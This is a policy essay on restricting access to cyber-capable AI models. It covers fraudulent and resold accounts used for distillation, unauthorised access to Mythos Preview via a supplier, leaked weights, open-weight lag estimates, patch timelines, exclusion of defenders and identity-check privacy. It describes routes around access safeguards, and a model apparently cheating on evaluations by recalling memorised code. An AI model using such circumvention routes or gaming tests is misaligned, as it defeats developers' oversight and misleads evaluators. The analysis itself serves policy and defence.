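People whom a developer would turn away can still get hold of a restricted capability. They may get access to the developer's model with a false identity, a stolen or rented account, or a job at an approved organisation. They may also use another model with the same capability. A rival may have released that model under looser rules, or someone may have trained it on the restricted model's answers or stolen the restricted model's weights. A developer that discovers a leak can close the account involved, but it can't shut down a model running on someone else's machine.

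### Fraudulent accounts

Stealing an account is probably the simplest way to get restricted access. Between June 2022 and May 2023, the security company Group-IB found saved ChatGPT logins on about 101,000 devices infected with password-stealing malware. Those were ordinary accounts, and physical security keys now make accounts with Daybreak approval much harder to take over. But approved users can still rent out their access, and if a tester types in a stranger's questions, the developer may mistake them for the tester's own work.

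The largest documented case involved a restriction based on location. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of evading this rule to distill Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

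The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by finding the same narrow, repetitive requests across many accounts. The companies had bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Fraudulent accounts most often came through sign-up routes meant for students, start-ups and security researchers.

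Anthropic can count its own traffic, so the totals are fairly credible. The attribution is harder to check because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It said it had high confidence in the attribution, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations, and TechInformed said none of the accused companies had responded by publication. According to Just Security, which treats the copying as established, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a congressional committee. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used the case to argue for export controls on chips. Its claim that the rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on copying is the weakest, since it cannot see how they trained their models.

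### Unapproved users of Mythos Preview

The accused companies sought a product that anyone in New York could buy, but Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. One member was an outside contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks.

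Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so the unauthorised access remains a credible allegation.

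If Bloomberg is right, the access restriction failed on its first day, even though Anthropic had chosen every customer. Vetting customers does not cover the contractors who help a developer run its service, and they may have access that no customer has. The group apparently did no harm, but Anthropic had not chosen its members.

### Stolen weights, copies and rivals

Other restricted models' weights have leaked, as Stable Diffusion's did. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. As with PGP in 1991, one copy outside the approved group was enough to defeat the restriction. No theft of a leading Anthropic or OpenAI model's weights is publicly known.

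Distillation passes on only what appears in the original model's answers. If the model refuses to write exploits, someone copying it gets few examples of exploits to train on. A gate may therefore slow the copying of restricted skills even when it can't prevent copying in general.

The results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, fit this explanation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, using ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The leading American models gained full control on about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the shortfall, but Moonshot may simply have had less computing power or put less effort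 into security tasks.

A rival can also reach the same capability and choose looser rules. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and then let anyone download them. Z.ai was not among the companies that Anthropic accused in February, so better checks on Claude accounts might not have delayed GLM-5.3. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risk reportedly did not cover open models.

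### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model with a similar test result and counting the months between the two release dates. The measured lag depends on the test and on how close the results must be to count as similar.

| Measure | Open-weight model | What counts as a match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Similar success rate on 70 tasks | 4 months |
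| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Getting about as far through a 32-step attack | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available on each day, January to May 2026 | Closed model not significantly better | 4 months |
| Barry, cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | Similar score on an index of cyber tests | 6–7 months |

The AISI figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts its result on short tasks more than its result on simulated networks. It tested only a few networks, and a model may stall in one because it loses track of a long job rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

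Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months on an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which that model would have matched the leading closed one. A match meant scoring higher in at least 5% of comparisons that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score raises the lag to six months. Even that may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, and companies don't always release their best closed models.

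Epoch AI's newer figure, from October, covers only cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The gap was smaller on some tasks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could be due to chance, and the two models were only four to five months apart. Anthropic ran this comparison on a competitor's product, but the result also makes its own model's lead look smaller.

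GLM-5.3 did less well in Irregular's tests, completing only three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test on finding flaws planted in public code, the model drew on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It may therefore be less good at finding flaws in code it has never seen. Closed models also rely on remembered code, so the problem affects both sides of the comparison.

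In November, the evaluation company Vals compared a restricted service with an open model by having them attack two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with Daybreak access, achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder network, GPT-6 Sol scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek scored 21. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, so an attacker could afford many more tries with the weaker model. Vals did not use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI restricts more tightly, so the gap between the open model and the best restricted model is probably wider.

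A lag of four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for cybersecurity in 2026, but it may not hold for later models. AISI warned that its July figures could not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in ability, and closed models have since improved again. Zorz describes results on AISI's hardened network, but they cover only OpenAI models and so can't be used to estimate the lag for open ones. None of the cyber figures measures the lag in biology.

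### What the gate is worth as equivalents spread

Once a comparable model is freely available, more of the harm would happen even with the gate. In the earlier cost-benefit example, gating stopped being worthwhile once more than about 86% of the harm would happen anyway. If the amounts in that example are yearly, it can also show what a delay is worth. Suppose half the harm would happen anyway for the first six months, and 95% after an open equivalent arrives at the end of that period.

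| Period | Gate's value compared with open release |
|---|---:|
| First six months | +$14.5 million |
| Next six months | −$3.5 million |
| Whole year | +$11 million |

The gate is worth having in this example, but the developer should loosen it after six months. If the equivalent arrived after one month, the gate would lose about $4 million over the year. Anthropic extended Mythos to all three tiers of its verification programme on 6 October. A week earlier, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had written in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived". It is unclear whether that prompted the change, but the timing fits.

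The example leaves out the lasting benefit of a delay. If defenders fix a flaw during the first six months, an attacker with an open model cannot exploit that flaw on updated machines afterwards.

### Six months to repair software

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone finds it, confirms it, and writes and publishes a repair, and users install that repair. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to publish a repair. Verizon estimated in 2024 that, once a repair was available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit. About 8% were still unfixed after a year.

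At that pace, half of the affected systems would be safe 145 days after someone reported the flaw. A six-month lead is about 182 days, so defenders would have to report a flaw within the first 37 days for half of the systems to be safe before the open model arrived. Flaws found in the third month would still be unfixed on most systems by then. This schedule is rough, since many makers need far less than 90 days, while less urgent repairs often wait longer.

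Browsers can do much better because they update themselves. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026 after getting Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. But some users are slow to update, so Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

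A published repair can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working exploits against six recent Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Once attackers have a model this capable, the days between publishing a repair and delivering it become much more dangerous. To use their lead fully, defenders have to get repairs installed before it ends. Afterwards, software makers have to deliver repairs sooner after publishing them.

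There is some evidence that early access helped companies find more flaws. According to a paper summarized by Mediafax, 13 large Glasswing partners disclosed about 120% more flaws than would be expected from the record of 267 Chinese technology companies without access. Measured against 26 large companies outside China, the increase was about 40%. The smaller figure is more convincing because those companies are more like the partners. But Anthropic chose the partners, and they may have been about to increase their security work anyway. Users also may not have repaired the disclosed flaws.

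Losses at each stage compound. If defenders found 60% of the flaws that an open model could later find, repaired 70% of those and got 80% of users to install the repairs, they would remove about a third of the exposure. Finding flaws faster would then help less than it seems, unless the people who write and install repairs could keep up.

### Is a leaking gate futile?

Critics can argue that once people can download a similar model elsewhere, a gate mainly burdens honest users, since criminals won't bother to apply. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* drew a milder conclusion from the Vals test, that access limits may work less well than developers expected. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to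 The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one attack can fend off millions more.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, calls that overstated. He says ransomware criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. His objection is strongest for organisations with old equipment and few security staff, which can't repair their systems quickly whatever model they have. Delangue's argument fits large technology companies better, many of which already qualify for restricted models.

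A gate can be worth having even if it leaks, partly because it delays access. The programmer and blogger jyn acknowledges this benefit, crediting Glasswing and Daybreak with repairs made before the capability became open. A gate can also deter misuse, and hosting a model leaves a record of its use. Anthropic says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, which it could not have done if they had been running a downloaded model. The resold accounts also suggest that hosted models are still worth some trouble to get. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But MiniMax wanted to build a product, and a criminal may be satisfied with an older model that works.

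Both sides could be right about different periods. A gate may protect people for several months and then do little to restrict that level of capability, while the developer's next model brings new capabilities to restrict.

Researchers could test whether the delay gave lasting protection by running an open model such as GLM-5.3 on software that Glasswing partners had already searched with a restricted model, and on similar software that nobody had searched with one. The delay would have given lasting protection if the open model found far fewer exploitable flaws in the partners' software, but would have achieved little if it found about as many in both. Researchers would have to match the programs for age, size and earlier security work, since the partners are among the best-defended companies in the world.

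The timing of attacks would provide a second test of whether gates hold back skilled misuse. If they do, attacks that depend on newly discovered flaws should increase after an open equivalent of the gated model is released. The release should make little difference if attackers already had comparable tools. Other causes could produce the same increase, so investigators would also need to identify the models attackers used. This is hardest when attackers ran an open model on a private machine.

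## Who is shut out, and who decides

Access restrictions that determined attackers can get around may still shut out honest defenders who lack the right certificate, subscription or employer. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decide for themselves which defenders to admit.

### How far access reaches

In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The 2,000 figure covers both of OpenAI's tiers and may count an organisation with several workspaces more than once.

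Independent researchers can normally join only the lowest tier at either company. Anthropic tested what the tiers allow by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack exercises, with five attempts at each. Without approved access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, according to Help Net Security. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attempts.

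OpenAI measured a similar gap on requests such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2% for Daybreak Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Both tests concentrate on techniques that the lower tiers block on purpose, so they are little guide to everyday defence. But a freelance tester who needs those techniques gains almost nothing by verifying their identity. Organisations can supervise their staff, which is a reason to trust them more, but a lone researcher with ten years of responsibly reported flaws may be a safer choice than a year-old company with two certificates.

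Cost excludes people too. Both programmes require individuals to have a paid plan, and subscribers to Anthropic's Pro plan also have to buy credits to use Mythos. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. The course and exam for the OSCP certificate cost about $1,750 in 2025, more than Nigeria's annual GDP per person. A small Nigerian testing firm might have to pay that twice to qualify for Red Team Access, unless it had a recent credit in the CVE list, which takes skill and time but no payment.

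### Defenders outside the United States

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that the first Glasswing members were mostly large American firms. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and ComplexDiscovery, a trade news site, named 14 of them. Of those 14, India was the only one that the World Bank does not class as high-income, and none was in Africa or Latin America.

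Anthropic said that most of the new members also provide critical infrastructure to other countries, so a software fix made in Germany may protect a hospital in Kenya. But nobody in the programme would be likely to search software that only Kenyan hospitals use. Anthropic also favoured organisations whose failure would do the most damage, and estimated that, for most of its partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allot scarce places, but the power company of a country with five million people will rank low however much the country depends on it.

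There is little evidence from defenders in poorer countries. In *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, tells security teams that they can apply to Anthropic's verification programme. The notice shows that news of the programme reached Thailand, but not that Anthropic has admitted anyone there.

OpenAI promised in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) to approve every verified American federal, state, local and tribal government body for Daybreak Blue at half price. They still have to request Red and pay the standard price for it. A city in Ohio can therefore count on access to Blue, while a city in Ghana would have to apply, if OpenAI offers Daybreak there at all.

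### The charge of kingmaking

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued in June that security companies now compete on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. It reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying favours firms with contacts, as patronage once favoured some applicants for licences to read forbidden books.

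Companies now also advertise their approval. Cycode, a security company, announced its admission to Anthropic's programme. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, another approved company, told SecurityBrief US that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". Rejected companies have little reason to publicise their rejection, so public statements probably make admission look easier than it is.

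The companies argue that published criteria and wider tiers limit favouritism. OpenAI said in April that it did not want to decide centrally who may defend themselves. Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts, and its October tiers are open to many kinds of applicant that Glasswing never reached. A rejected firm can now at least point to the criteria it met. But meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval, and the Glasswing members Anthropic had picked itself went straight into the top tier.

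Both developers sell their own security products, which gives them a conflict of interest. On 21 August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in its scanning product, Claude Security, while its partners' products were still "coming soon". The partners may have needed time to build the model in. But a security vendor in this position relies on a competitor for its best component and has no independent body to complain to if the competitor delays or refuses access. Open-weight models limit the developers' power somewhat, since a rejected vendor can use one that is several months behind.

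### Other bodies that could decide

Other professions leave admission to a licensing board with legal powers, a professional body that examines its members, or a public registry that lists everyone who meets fixed criteria.

| | Expertise | Speed | Appeal | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Knows the model and sees how people use it | Days to weeks | New application, with no outside review | Sells access and rival products |
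| Licensing board | Depends on its members, but may have power to demand records | Often months | Usually a hearing, then the courts | Members may keep out competitors |
| Professional body | Strong on skill, weak on what a model can do | Depends on exam dates | Usually internal | Earns fees from exams and members |
| Public registry | Needs little judgement once the criteria exist | Fast for simple cases | Correction of a wrong entry | Small, unless officials misuse it |

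AI developers could draw on Singapore's licensing system for penetration testers. Since 2022, Singapore has required companies and individuals who sell penetration testing to hold a two-year licence. Applicants must be "fit and proper", and anyone the licensing officer refuses can appeal to a minister. If Anthropic accepted this licence as evidence, it could consider the freelance testers whom Red Team Access now excludes.

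Practitioners who run a board may use it to protect their trade. North Carolina's dental board, whose members were mostly practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law. A board of established security firms could easily set standards that new firms cannot meet.

None of these outside bodies would see what an approved user does with a model, and a developer may have to cut someone off within minutes. It would make sense to have an outside body certify people and hear appeals, and to let the developer suspend an account immediately, provided it justifies the decision to that body afterwards. The main danger is that several developers might come to rely on the same body. A tester whom Anthropic rejects can still try OpenAI, but a mistake by a shared licensing board could exclude that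 tester from every developer that relies on it.

### What an identity check leaves behind

Persona holds the photo ID and any selfie that applicants to Anthropic's programme submit, so applicants have to trust a business they did not choose.

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, shows how this can go wrong. In October 2025 it disclosed that attackers had obtained data through an outside company that handled customer support. It said they may have seen the government IDs of about 70,000 users, as well as some users' names, email addresses, messages to support staff and the last four digits of their payment cards. The attackers claimed to have many more IDs, which Discord denied.

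The IDs belonged to people who had appealed a decision about their age. An appeal protects users from a wrong rejection, but someone has to keep their documents while reviewing the case. A developer that adds an appeal process to its gate should set a deletion date for that evidence too.

People can change a stolen password, but not their face or date of birth. Criminals can use a stolen ID to open accounts in the victim's name, possibly including accounts with AI developers, though requiring a live selfie makes that harder. Attackers who obtained a list of approved security testers would know whose accounts are worth stealing. The list could also expose researchers who publish under a pseudonym for fear of punishment by their own government.

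Deleting documents quickly greatly reduces how many a company holds. If 100,000 people a year submitted documents, a company that deleted them after seven days would hold about 1,900 sets at any time. A company that kept them for three years would eventually hold 300,000.

### Proving a qualification without giving a name

Cryptographers have designed credentials that let people prove one fact about themselves and hide the rest. A security tester could use one as follows:

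1. A certification body checks the tester's identity and exam result. It then issues a digitally signed credential tied to a secret number on the tester's phone.
2. When the tester applies for access, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be "I hold an unexpired testing certificate from this body".
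3. The AI developer checks the proof with the certification body's public key. It learns that the statement is true, but not the tester's name or certificate number.

If the phone makes a fresh proof for every session, the developer cannot tell that two sessions belong to the same person. It would then be unable to notice an attack that someone had split into many harmless-looking requests. A common solution is to give each user a fixed pseudonym, P, for each developer:

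P = F(k, d)

Here k is the secret number, d identifies the developer, and F is a function that nobody can practically reverse. Anthropic would see the same pseudonym every time and could ban it. OpenAI would see a different one, so the two companies could not tell they were dealing with the same attacker.

Revocation is also harder. A certification body would normally publish the number of a cancelled certificate, but the proof hides that number. The phone has to prove that the hidden number is not on the list of cancelled certificates, which takes more computing and requires the list to be up to date. A banned user could also return under a new pseudonym if the body issued a second credential with a different secret. To prevent that, the body has to keep a record of who already has one, which means storing some identity data. Investigators would have only a pseudonym unless a third party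 kept the matching name, and that third party would become a target for thieves.

Anonymous credentials suit age limits better than access to attack tools. A site that only needs to know whether a visitor is over 18 rarely has a reason to track that person afterwards, but a developer that lets someone write exploits has good reason to want to know who they are. The European Commission has been developing an app for age checks. Anonymity may also be weak for specialists. If only 30 people in a country hold a certificate, anyone who reveals their country and certificate can be identified as one of those 30.

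### Credits, shared services and public programmes

Developers can most easily widen access by subsidising it. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support for organisations such as water utilities, local governments, small banks and open-source projects, starting in the United States. It wants them to use the subsidy within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) notes that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. Divided among the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States, it would come to about $11,000 each. A town could spend that on a lot of scanning, but not on hiring someone to act on the results.

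Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, after giving $4 million in direct donations. The donations may be worth more than their size suggests, because they can pay maintainers to write fixes.

The early results show why staff matter. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, Glasswing partners and Anthropic found about 135,000 flaws, and developers had released just over 9,300 patches by October. One patch can fix several flaws, and many flaws are minor. Still, if organisations with large security teams fall this far behind on patching, a small water company is unlikely to keep up.

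Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call organisations that underinvest in security "trailing-edge". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which Anthropic requires of organisations with Defense Access. Most of the businesses without it would have to change how their staff log in before they could join.

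Shared services avoid some of these problems because a security company runs the model for many clients. Ee and Kraprayoon recommend starting with providers that already have large customer bases. In OpenAI's partner programme, only the partners get direct access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. Partners have announced more than 35 products and services that use the Daybreak models, but that is weak evidence of uptake because it does not show how many hospitals or utilities use them. Ee and Kraprayoon also doubt that vendors will build much for such a small and fragmented market. An intruder who broke into one provider could reach many clients at once.

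The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, wants the government to do more of this work. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* proposes grants, training, free public tools and direct services like the scanning that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, already provides. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say that officials, who have access to classified threat information that developers lack, should also negotiate access agreements covering federal agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. Ee and Kraprayoon would also send engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities, and have national laboratories test new tools on replicas of control systems.

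Parts of this already exist. A federal programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. OpenAI has begun a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among American state and local bodies, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many defenders are taking part.

A larger public programme would need staff and money that the government has recently cut. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, and MS-ISAC began charging its members after its federal funding ended that September. Public control would not remove favouritism. When officials approved GPT-5.6 customers one by one in June, they published no criteria, whereas Anthropic now publishes its own. An American programme would also put American agencies and infrastructure first. Countries too small or poor to negotiate their own agreements would depend on others to repair shared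 software.
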